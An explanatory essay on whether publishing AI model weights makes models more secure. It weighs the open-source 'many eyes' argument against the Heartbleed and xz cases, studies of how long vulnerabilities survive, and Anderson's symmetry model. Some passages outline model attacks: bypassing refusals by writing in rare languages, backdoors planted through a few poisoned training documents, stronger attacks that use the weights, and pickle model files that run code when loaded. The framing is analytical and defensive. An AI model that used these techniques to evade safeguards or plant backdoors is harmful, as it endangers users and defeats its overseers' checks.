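# Does openness make AI models more secure? The open-source software argument and its limits

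## The open-source argument and what a model release publishes

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. People can use a closed model only through servers run by its developer or a host. Governments and companies disagree about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of very capable models. One argument for publishing them comes from open-source software, which includes much of the code that runs the internet. Anyone can read this code, so anyone can find its faults and help fix them. If openness makes software more secure, the argument goes, it should do the same for AI models.

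### The letter of July 2026 and the reply

On 24 July 2026 a group of 25 companies and organisations made this case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Shepard's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) reports that a week earlier the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that policymakers in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open weights in general.

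Much of their letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. On security, they argue that a broad community of researchers can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve it. They add that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot check. They write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They also concede "real and distinct risks", because released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The Linux Foundation, one of the signatories, went further three days later. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) attributes the success of open source to its observability and asks policymakers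 to treat open models as defensive assets.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control, and wrote that his company had never advocated banning them. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely" and gave biology as his example. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and decisions based on the results.

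The two positions are closer than the headlines made them look. The signatories write that transparency *can* be more secure and that safety *may* depend on openness, while Amodei denies only that the benefits necessarily follow. They disagree on a question of fact, and the letter gives no example of outsiders finding and repairing a flaw in a published model.

Commercial interest explains much of who signed the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every additional model in use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that Nvidia announced a plan in March to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. The report describes Microsoft as hedging, since it is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out the computing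 power that open models run on. Meta has long published its Llama models, and giving a model away puts downward pressure on closed rivals' prices. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that could not afford to train a large model themselves.

Constantin noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that the letter's first-day signatories did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the sellers of closed models who stood to gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and cheap open models threaten their margins. Commercial interest would therefore predict Anthropic's absence but not OpenAI's signature. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters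 about AI development*, and a later copy of the letter lists more than 270. None of this shows whether the security argument is right.

Later that year, Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who runs a Linux Foundation body for AI agents, answered that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, which allows people to fix them. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports both remarks. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for releasing open-weight models, announced that it might withhold the weights of a model that reaches the frontier in a dangerous field unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety.

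### Linus's law and Kerckhoffs's principle

Gilbert's answer is a version of the many-eyes argument, which goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote in public, worked so well. Raymond's explanation, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. More formally, the law says that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

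Raymond argued that each new user stresses a program in a slightly different way, and each programmer brings different tools and habits, so a bug that baffles one person may be plain to another. He also argued that people can search for bugs in parallel with little coordination, and that those who send in fixes are self-selected, since they cared enough to use the program, learn how it works and produce a plausible repair.

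The word "obscurity" in the letter comes from a different, much older tradition. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, required that a cipher system not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The modern form of this principle is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

Linus's law and Kerckhoffs's principle are different claims, though people often conflate them. Raymond predicts what people will do once code is public, whereas Kerckhoffs sets a requirement for the design, which a system meets or fails whether or not anyone publishes it. A good cipher meets that requirement even while its design is secret. Linus's law depends on competent people reading the code, and a program can be public for years without any doing so.

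*Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (Schneier, 2002) makes the same distinction. Schneier points out that Kerckhoffs's principle requires only that publication do no damage, not that a system be published. He thinks publishing is wise only if many people are able and willing to evaluate the system, and if others on the same side build similar systems and can learn from the mistakes. Cryptography meets both conditions, but missile guidance fails the second because few friendly parties could use the algorithms and some enemies could, so Schneier would keep them secret.

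Published models plainly have something like Schneier's community of able evaluators. It is much less clear that the people who learn from a published model are mostly on the same side, and Amodei disputes something close to this when he denies that access necessarily favours defenders. Schneier also writes that anything that must stay secret for a system to be secure is really part of the key. If a closed model's refusals hold up only because attackers do not have the weights, then the weights are part of the key, and publishing them publishes the key. Kerckhoffs's principle, taken strictly, therefore requires safeguards that survive publication, and it is not a reason to publish a model whose safeguards would fail once the weights were public.

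Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) argue in *Increased security through open source* that one should go beyond Kerckhoffs and publish the code as well as the design. They define a system's *security* by the number and severity of its vulnerabilities, and its *exposure* as the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing code adds no bugs, so security is unchanged, but exposure rises at first because attackers can now see the existing bugs. It falls only as people find those bugs, write patches and install them. Hoepman and Jacobs therefore limit their argument to general-purpose computers. They write that different considerations may apply to embedded systems, whose owners usually cannot patch the software easily. Much of the dispute over open weights is about whether a downloaded model is more like software on a general-purpose computer or software in an embedded system.

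### The four steps

Suppose a program receives a user name over a network and copies it into a block of memory with room for 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. If somebody sends 300 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever is next in memory. By choosing those characters carefully, an attacker may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions.

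Openness removes this danger only if four things happen. People outside the project must be able to *inspect* the code, and here they can read the line that copies the name. Somebody must *find* the fault, by noticing that no line compares the length with 64 or by feeding the program long names until it crashes. Somebody must *repair* it, which here takes one added line that rejects names longer than 64 characters. The maintainers can read that line, see that it does what it should, and rerun their tests. Finally, somebody must *distribute the repair* in a new release that reaches the computers running the old version. Until then, the fix doesn't protect the people who run the program, and it may even put them at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the two versions to learn where the old one is weak.

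Raymond's account covers all of these steps, although the slogan mentions only the eyeballs. Torvalds corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge". Frequent releases then carried the fixes to users. The July letter covers the steps less completely. Its signatories discuss examining models, identifying vulnerabilities and developing safeguards, but they do not explain how an improved model would replace the copies people already have. They admit that modified versions are hard to trace, which suggests that those copies would often not be replaced.

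Torvalds's order of difficulty may also be reversed for models. Any patient user can come across a bad output, but fixing the model so that it stops producing such outputs is harder because of what developers publish.

### What is in a release

A model release is a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all of the space. The folder also contains a small file that describes the structure of the network, another that specifies how to split text into pieces, a licence, some documentation, and either the code that loads and runs the model or a pointer to a standard program that does so. Some developers also include their training code, but few include the training data, partly for legal reasons. Anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted or personal material, and the owners of licensed data rarely agree to its publication.

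*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, sorts well-known language models by what their developers had published as of October 2026. The table gives some of the study's examples.

| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| No weights, data or training code (closed model) | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
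| Weights and training code | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights and training data | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Weights, training code and all or most of the data (fully open model) | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

The July letter asks for less than the table's bottom row describes. It defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. Releasing the weights alone clearly lets anyone download, modify and run a model, but it is doubtful whether it lets them inspect it.

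### Weights, source code and compiled programs

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out more or less random, and training repeatedly adjusts all of them by tiny amounts to make the text in the training data more probable. People don't write the weights by hand, and in general no single weight represents a rule.

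In the program that copies user names, by contrast, the fault is on the line of source code that copies the name, and a reader can point to what is missing. Before the program runs, a compiler translates the source into machine instructions. These are tedious to read, but each has a defined effect, and specialists with the right tools can reconstruct the logic. Hoepman and Jacobs observe that attackers find faults in closed programs fairly quickly this way.

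Like a compiled program, weights are the product of a process, and a computer can run them directly, but the material used to make them is kept elsewhere. Weights are much harder to read, though. A researcher can know every multiplication that a model performed and still be unable to explain why it refused one request and granted another. Zingg and colleagues describe this as the lack of a clear semantic link between a model's weights and its behaviour. Yet weights are easy to change. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can turn a general model into one that writes lyrics in the style of Stephen Sondheim, an example from *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024). A person can fine-tune a model without understanding how it works, but without that understanding they cannot say with confidence what else has changed.

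Nobel and colleagues think that the training data comes closer to being a model's true source code. The standard definition of open source requires a project to publish its code in the form that people would prefer for making changes, and they argue that a release without training data fails that test. They compare the weights to a cake, from which nobody can reliably work out the ingredients or how it was baked. They therefore call models such as Llama "open-access" rather than "open source".

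Publishing a model's training code and data still does not make it as easy to verify as ordinary open-source software. With ordinary software, a sceptic can rebuild the program from its source and compare the result with the official copy bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues explain why this fails for a large model even when its developer has published everything. Two training runs on the same data with the same code yield different weights, and very few organisations could pay for a second run anyway. The data is also too large to read closely, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Outsiders can read the training code, search the data and retrain parts of the model as a rough check, but they have to trust the developer that the published data produced the published weights.

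### Two kinds of access and two kinds of fault

Testers distinguish black-box from white-box access. With *black-box access*, a person can send inputs and see outputs, which is all that users of a closed model get. With *white-box access*, a person has the weights and can record the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer, calculate which small change to an input would push the output in a chosen direction, or fine-tune the model and observe the effect. Open weights give everyone white-box access, including attackers. Zingg and colleagues cite work in which attacks that use the weights outperform the best attacks that don't, and sometimes also work on other models, including closed ones.

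Outsiders can do plenty of useful testing with only black-box access, so outside scrutiny does not require open weights. Publishing the weights does, however, end the developer's control over that testing. The developer of a closed model chooses which outsiders may test it, how far they may go and, often, what happens to the findings, as Nobel and colleagues complain.

Testers also find two kinds of problem, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from calling both "vulnerabilities". One kind, a *software vulnerability*, is a fault in code that an attacker can exploit and that a change to the code can remove. Model releases have these too. For example, the program that loads a file of weights may lack a length check, and the four steps then apply as they do to any other program. Software of this kind makes up a fair amount of what the signatories want to protect. The Linux Foundation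 stresses that an AI agent consists of a model and a good deal of surrounding software that lets the model observe its situation and act. The open-source argument applies to that software with hardly any need for analogy.

A *model flaw* is unwanted behaviour that comes from the weights. Zingg and colleagues discuss a well-documented example in which a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply when the same request arrives in a language that was rare in its training data. The training probably covered that language well enough for the model to answer, but not well enough for it to recognise the harm. Safety training in more languages helps, but a developer can't fix the flaw by adding a line of code, because no line of code is wrong. Zingg and colleagues report that light repairs, such as fine-tuning a model or training it to forget something, are unreliable and sometimes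 only hide the problem. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but far too expensive to repeat for each flaw discovered.

Fixes are also harder to distribute for open-weight models than for ordinary software, which has app stores, package managers and automatic updates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version but can't guarantee that people who build on the old one will adopt it. Many will have altered their copies, so an update may not be compatible. Unlike with code, outsiders also have no good way to contribute improvements to the original model.

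### Harms the operator wants and harms the operator does not want

Better methods might remove some of these practical obstacles, but there is another they would not remove. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the American government's work on the security of open-source software, applies its experience to AI in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. The agency sorts harms by whether the person or organization running the model intends them. Intended harms include using a model to carry out cyberattacks or to make sexual images of people without their consent. Unintended harms include those caused by a security hole in a model that a power company has installed.

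The many-eyes argument was made for harms that the software's users want to avoid. If outsiders discover a backdoor in the power company's model and somebody produces a clean version, the company has every reason to install it. Ordinary software works like this because the person who runs a faulty program is usually the one it harms. But suppose outsiders discover a phrasing that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, and the developer publishes a version that resists it. The person who wants the weapon will keep the old copy, so the fix will not reach the copies that matter, even if inspection, discovery and repair all go perfectly. Zingg and colleagues add that careful users who do update have not made anyone safer, because the attack targets the public rather than those users.

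Openness could still help against deliberate misuse in other ways. Developers can learn from published failures when they train their next model, and defenders can run capable models of their own, though Amodei disputes this last point more directly than any other in the letter. That argument depends on whether defenders gain more from a capability than attackers do, and the history of bug-fixing in Linux has little bearing on that question. CISA expects malicious operators to get around many of the protections in a model. It looks instead to filtering the training data of widely distributed models, supporting victims, and writing ordinary software that can withstand attacks by people or AI.

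CISA is more hopeful about the harms that operators want to avoid, and expects public study to help secure open models against them much as it helps secure open-source code. This depends on developers publishing their training data, which most open-weight releases do not include. When a developer publishes weights and training code but withholds the training data, CISA writes, users have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate any vulnerabilities in the model". The agency therefore holds the developers of such models, rather than the public, responsible for making sure that the outputs are safe.

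## The record of public review in open-source software

The two best-known failures of open-source security, Heartbleed in 2014 and the xz Utils backdoor in 2024, both involved code that anyone could read. Heartbleed was a mistake that nobody reported for two years. The xz backdoor was deliberate, and its author hid it where readers were unlikely to look.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library of code that encrypts traffic between computers, and in 2014 a large share of the world's web servers relied on it. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. The programmer who wrote this feature forgot to check the stated length against the length of the message that actually arrived. An attacker could therefore send a one-byte message, claim that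 it was about 64,000 bytes long, and get back that byte plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords or the server's private key, which would let the attacker impersonate the site.

A second member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the heartbeat code before it entered the public repository at the end of 2011, and users received it in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, independently found the fault in the spring of 2014. Mehta was auditing OpenSSL's code. The engineers were improving their own testing tools, which send a program unusual inputs and don't need its source code. Only Mehta found the fault in the way Raymond describes, and by then it had been public for more than two years.

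The fix for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, was a few lines of code that discard any heartbeat message claiming to be longer than it is. OpenSSL released it on 7 April 2014, the day the flaw became public, but websites took longer to install it. A team led by Zakir Durumeric repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites and found that about 11% of those offering encryption were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, and about 3% in early June. Installing the fix did not secure keys that attackers might already have copied, and most affected sites did not replace theirs within the next month.

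At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. In February 2015 Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, asked why damaging faults kept turning up in open-source code if Linus's law was true. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) records his answer: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking." That defence limits the law to code that people actually read.

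### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files that most versions of Linux include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful patches. The following year several other accounts, which seem to have existed for little else, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Tan became a co-maintainer and eventually took over making the releases. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

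The two versions that Tan released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. Its machine code was in the public repository, disguised as damaged compressed files like those the project keeps to test how its software handles bad input. Such files look like random bytes to a reader. Tan added the script that activated the code only to the packaged archive from which Linux distributors build the software. These archives routinely contain generated scripts that the repository lacks. Someone could therefore have read every line of source code in the repository without seeing how the attack worked.

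On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of xz Utils. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance on a test version of Linux when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the xz library, compared the archive with the repository, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. Distributors went back to older versions of xz within days. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux and a few frequently updated ones, so few production machines had it.

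Both sides can cite this case as evidence. Freund could investigate because the code and the archives were public. With a closed program, he might have sent the vendor a complaint about slow logins. But nobody reading the code had raised an alarm, and Freund would have had no reason to look if the backdoor had run faster.

Tan got in because the project accepted work from strangers, which is a separate decision from publishing its code. Hoepman and Jacobs had drawn this distinction long before, after Linux developers caught a backdoor in November 2003 that somebody had disguised as a harmless error check. A company can publish its program and accept changes only from its own staff.

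### How long faults survive

Two famous cases cannot show how well public review works in general. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, measured how well it worked for OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if the supply of faults was not shrinking there, it was presumably not shrinking in less careful projects either.

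In "Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used OpenBSD's security page and four public databases to collect 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, a period that covers fifteen versions of the system. They then checked old versions of the code by hand to find when each vulnerability first appeared. Of the 140, 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied. The old code wasn't unusually bad, though, because 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first.

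Half of those 87 vulnerabilities went unreported for at least 2.6 years after the release of that first version. The developers had audited the code extensively shortly before the study period, so they had presumably missed many of the 87. But reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the report dates suggested that people had found about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in that first version by the end of the period.

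Ozment and Schechter's evidence is limited because nobody knows how hard people were looking. Reports would also fall if searchers lost interest or moved on to newer code, and the study could not correct for this. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had earlier failed to rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant for years. His data showed no convincing decline for three of the four operating systems he examined, one of them open source. Ozment and Schechter think their result differs partly because they dated each fault from the code itself, whereas the dates in his database were often wrong.

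*Is open source security a myth*, a later article in a computing magazine, suggests that a lifetime of 2.6 years seems to refute Raymond. The figure does count against his word "quickly". But the falling number of reports supports the more modest claim that a committed team working in public can reduce the number of old faults over several years.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added the open-source Firefox browser. The median time from the release that introduced the faulty lines to the release of a patch was 477 days for OpenBSD's 263 vulnerabilities and 308 days for Firefox's 1,630. A quarter of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than three years. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox does better partly because it has a much larger community of developers and publishes several test versions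 before each release, which is what Raymond would recommend. But Firefox also had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code. In both projects the code as a whole became safer with age, while newly written code showed no steady improvement.

### More people on the same code

If many eyes make code safer, one might expect files that more people have worked on to have fewer vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested this idea, known as Linus's law, against the opposite worry that too many contributors make code less secure. They studied the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in the version that Red Hat shipped to business customers. They used the project's logs to see who had changed each file and compared this with the kernel's known vulnerabilities.

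Meneely's 2011 follow-up dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. Between 3% and 6% of files in the three projects had a vulnerability discovered after release, and files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have one. Williams (2020) remarks that this is "not quite what Linus' Law says" and puts the difference at a factor of four.

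But these studies count the people who changed a file, while Linus's law is mainly about people who read and test the code. Files that many developers change also tend to be large, busy and important, so they have more room for mistakes and more people look for mistakes in them. A vulnerability that nobody has found doesn't appear in the data, so files that few people look at may seem safer than they are.

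A study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, looks more directly at how the number of reviewers relates to security. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities. Files with more reviewers were vulnerable more often, while files whose reviewers had experience with security problems were vulnerable less often. The first result does not show that reviewers do harm, since developers may well assign extra reviewers to risky code. The second suggests that reviewers' security experience matters more than their number.

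### Open and closed programs compared

None of this shows whether closed software does better. *Is open source security a myth* compares the published vulnerabilities and patches of 17 widely used packages, some open and some closed, and reports no significant difference in how vulnerabilities became known or how vendors patched them. In *Software Vulnerabilities*, Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005) examined several years of data on operating systems and found that open-source projects released patches only marginally faster. Hoepman and Jacobs, however, cite earlier evidence that open-source patches arrive almost twice as fast.

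These comparisons are old, and they can't separate the effect of publishing the code from other differences between, say, Windows and Linux. Windows has far more users, for instance, so its faults are more valuable to attackers and more people run into them. Still, if publishing source code made a large difference to security on its own, that difference should have been easier to see.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

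There is a theoretical reason to expect little difference in security between open and closed software. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that anything that makes faults easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally, and that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel out.

He started from a standard model of how software improves with testing. Some faults show up every ten minutes and others once in a thousand years. Testers find the frequent ones first, so the remaining faults are increasingly rare. If fault number i shows up at a rate E<sub>i</sub>, the chance that it goes unnoticed through t hours of testing is e<sup>−E<sub>i</sub>t</sup>. Adding up the remaining faults in a large program gives an overall failure rate of roughly K/t after t hours, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with.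 Ten times as much testing therefore produces a program that fails a tenth as often.

If K is 1 for a program, and testers who can read the source code spend 10,000 hours finding and removing vulnerabilities, an attacker who can also read the source will need about 10,000 hours to find one they missed.

Now suppose that the company keeps its code secret, and that this makes every fault ten times harder to find. If only the attacker lacked the source, the attacker would need 100,000 hours. But the testers lack it too, so their 10,000 hours accomplish only what 1,000 hours would have accomplished with the source. They leave more faults behind, enough that an attacker who had the source would find one in about 1,000 hours. Without the source, that search takes ten times as long, which brings it back to 10,000 hours. Secrecy has made no difference. (Anderson's own example uses a factor of seven,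 but any number gives the same result.)

A company could try to combine the benefits of open and closed source by letting its staff test a program with the source code and then releasing it without the code. Anderson thought this would help only briefly. Dozens of employees may test a commercial product, but tens of thousands of outsiders then try it out, and their combined testing soon exceeds the staff's even if an hour of it is only a hundredth as effective.

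Anderson set out the argument's assumptions in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough faults for statistics to apply, the faults must be independent of one another, people must come across them at random, and any fault a tester finds must be removed at once. Without the last assumption, the argument fails. If testers report faults and nobody fixes them, 10,000 hours of testing leave the program as weak as it was. An attacker who can read the source is still ten times faster, and nothing offsets that advantage.

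Anderson did not think that real systems meet these conditions. He wanted people to stop arguing about openness in general and look for what makes it help or harm security in a particular case. These are the most useful examples from his long list.

| What upsets the balance | Anderson's example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors are slow to fix faults, and customers are slow to install the fixes | IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them | Attackers |
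| Somebody publishes a new type of attack | It is easier to look for the weakness in Linux's source than to build tests for Windows | Attackers of open systems, for a while |
| Vendors prefer to keep quiet | One vendor spent a nine-month notice period arguing about which department was to blame | Attackers of closed systems |
| Programmers take more care when others will read their code | Skilled graduate students give much of their labour to open projects | Defenders of open systems |
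| Volunteers avoid dull work | Few check Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as an enemy government might | Attackers of open systems |
| Faults resemble each other | After the first published attacks on the processors that protect bank PINs, researchers soon found many more | Attackers |

Another item on his list favours attackers whether or not the code is open. Suppose a program has a million faults, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one fault and can find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand faults, with about a one in a thousand chance of finding the attacker's. This also explains Rescorla's suggestion that publishing and fixing vulnerabilities may do net harm. If a program has that many faults, removing one hardly protects the people who install the patch, while everyone who has not installed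 it becomes an easy target.

The model does not apply to the xz backdoor, because Tan chose its hiding place so that testers would not find it at random.

### When disclosure helps the defender

Anderson's argument is about how hard a weakness is to find. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, was more interested in how long it stays secret after someone finds it. In a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, he asked why soldiers hide their defences while computer experts insist that there is no security through obscurity.

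His main example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. It works very well against the first burglar. If that burglar survives and tells friends where the pit is, it no longer works against anyone, and the owner has to dig a new one. Secrecy therefore helps most against a first attack, and it loses its value as attackers try again, learn from their attempts and share what they learn. The owner can keep some of the advantage by digging several pits or moving them, so that each attack is again like the first.

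Widely sold software is close to the worst case for secrecy. An attacker can try thousands of inputs on a private copy, and whatever works there will work on every other copy because they all have the same flaws. Hiding the design therefore helps the defender little. Disclosure brings in outside experts, helps people who need to connect their own systems to the software, and puts pressure on the owner to fix flaws. Swire adds that companies with monopoly power and government agencies will tend to hide more than is good for everyone else.

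He makes an exception for surveillance. A burglar who falls into a pit knows where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera may learn nothing, so the camera can stay useful through many break-ins. An organisation could therefore publish its login system's code and still have good reason to keep secret how it detects intruders.

### AI bug-finding in 2026

For most of this history, a shortage of skilled people willing to search for faults limited public review. AI models have begun to change that, and some of the clearest figures come from Firefox. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) gather them from the companies' own announcements in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla later credited a stronger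 model, Claude Mythos Preview, with finding 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and said it had fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from a nine-year period, or about 15 a month. The two counts use different methods, and some of the 423 in the newer count would probably not have qualified for the older one, but that can hardly explain all of such a large gap. Anthropic also reported long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, whose developers had been auditing their code since the 1990s. Public review had evidently missed many bugs that the models were able to find.

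The thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that Anthropic claimed across the major operating systems and browsers were candidates, meaning that a model suspected a fault and a person might still have to confirm it. Pesoli and colleagues separate the effort of producing a candidate from the effort of checking it, showing that it matters, preparing a fix, and getting that fix reviewed and released. AI has made producing candidates much easier. It has helped less with the other steps, several of which fall to maintainers.

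Suppose a model sends a project 1,000 reports, one in ten describes a real vulnerability, and each takes an hour to check. The maintainers will spend 1,000 hours confirming 100 vulnerabilities before reviewing any patches. Halving the price of running the model would not reduce that time. Reports that include an input that triggers the fault, a test and a draft repair do save maintainers time, and AI can help produce these too. Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck to move from finding faults to validating and fixing them and releasing the fixes. Their argument rests on public announcements and a simple accounting model rather than measurements of maintainers' work. Two of the three have ties to the security company Bynario, and the third works at Vanta, which sells compliance software. Still, the Firefox figures fit the argument reasonably well. Mozilla describes a system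 that removes duplicate reports, tracks bugs, checks patches and feeds them into releases, and it has paid staff to run that system.

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Pesoli and colleagues expect these projects to be strained the most, because AI can increase the number of vulnerability reports much faster than projects can add volunteers. OpenSSL had one full-time developer when Heartbleed became public, and xz Utils relied mainly on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. If a project like these receives more valid reports than it can handle, known faults will take longer to repair, and attackers can meanwhile search for them by running similar models on the same public code.

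## Malicious model files and flaws in model-loading software

The open-source argument should apply to AI most easily where the fault is in code. Some model files can run a program on the computer that opens them, and the software that opens model files also has bugs.

### How opening a model can run a program

A running model exists in memory as a collection of objects in Python, the language most people use for machine learning. To share the model, its developer has to turn those objects into a file, and the recipient's computer has to rebuild them. Python's built-in tool for this is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most of them do something harmless, such as creating a number or adding it to a list, but a few make Python find a function by name and call it.

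*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why pickle works this way. Some objects are too complicated to rebuild from stored values alone, so programmers can name a function for Python to call when it loads the file. A legitimate model file might use this to call a function that reads weights from the disk. But pickle accepts almost any function, including one that runs operating-system commands. Loading the model is enough to trigger the attack, even if the victim never prompts it. Malicious pickle files have stolen login details and given attackers remote control of victims' computers. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, but pickle was convenient, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, used it by default.

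### Malicious uploads

Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing models, and anyone can upload to it. Outsiders can use a standard Python tool to list the instructions in a pickle file there without loading it. In 2024 the security company JFrog flagged about 100 suspicious models on the site. One of them, goober2, tried to open a connection to a remote computer. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that goober2 and many of the others seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them as tests.

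More recent searches have found a few clearly malicious models. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a tool that runs models and monitors what they do to the computer. It flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. That count excludes models that needed extra software to run and any attacks the tool missed. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four malicious models that the researchers reported to Hugging Face. One gave control of the victim's machine to a server that the attacker rented from Amazon, and Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

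Removing an upload stops new downloads, but it does not delete copies people already have. Ordinary software has the same problem. CISA wants sites that distribute models to work towards the security principles it helped write for sites that distribute open-source code.

### What scanners flag

Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), too many to check by hand. The company had worked with Microsoft to build PickleScan, an open-source scanner, according to JFrog. PickleScan reads a file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face later added commercial scanners and now shows the results beside each file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major model-sharing site with built-in scanners.

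The number of flagged models depends heavily on what the scanner's maker counts as a problem. Protect AI, which supplies one of the commercial scanners, reported in *4M Models Scanned* that it had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. It flags any file that can run code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look safe. The total therefore includes many harmless files.

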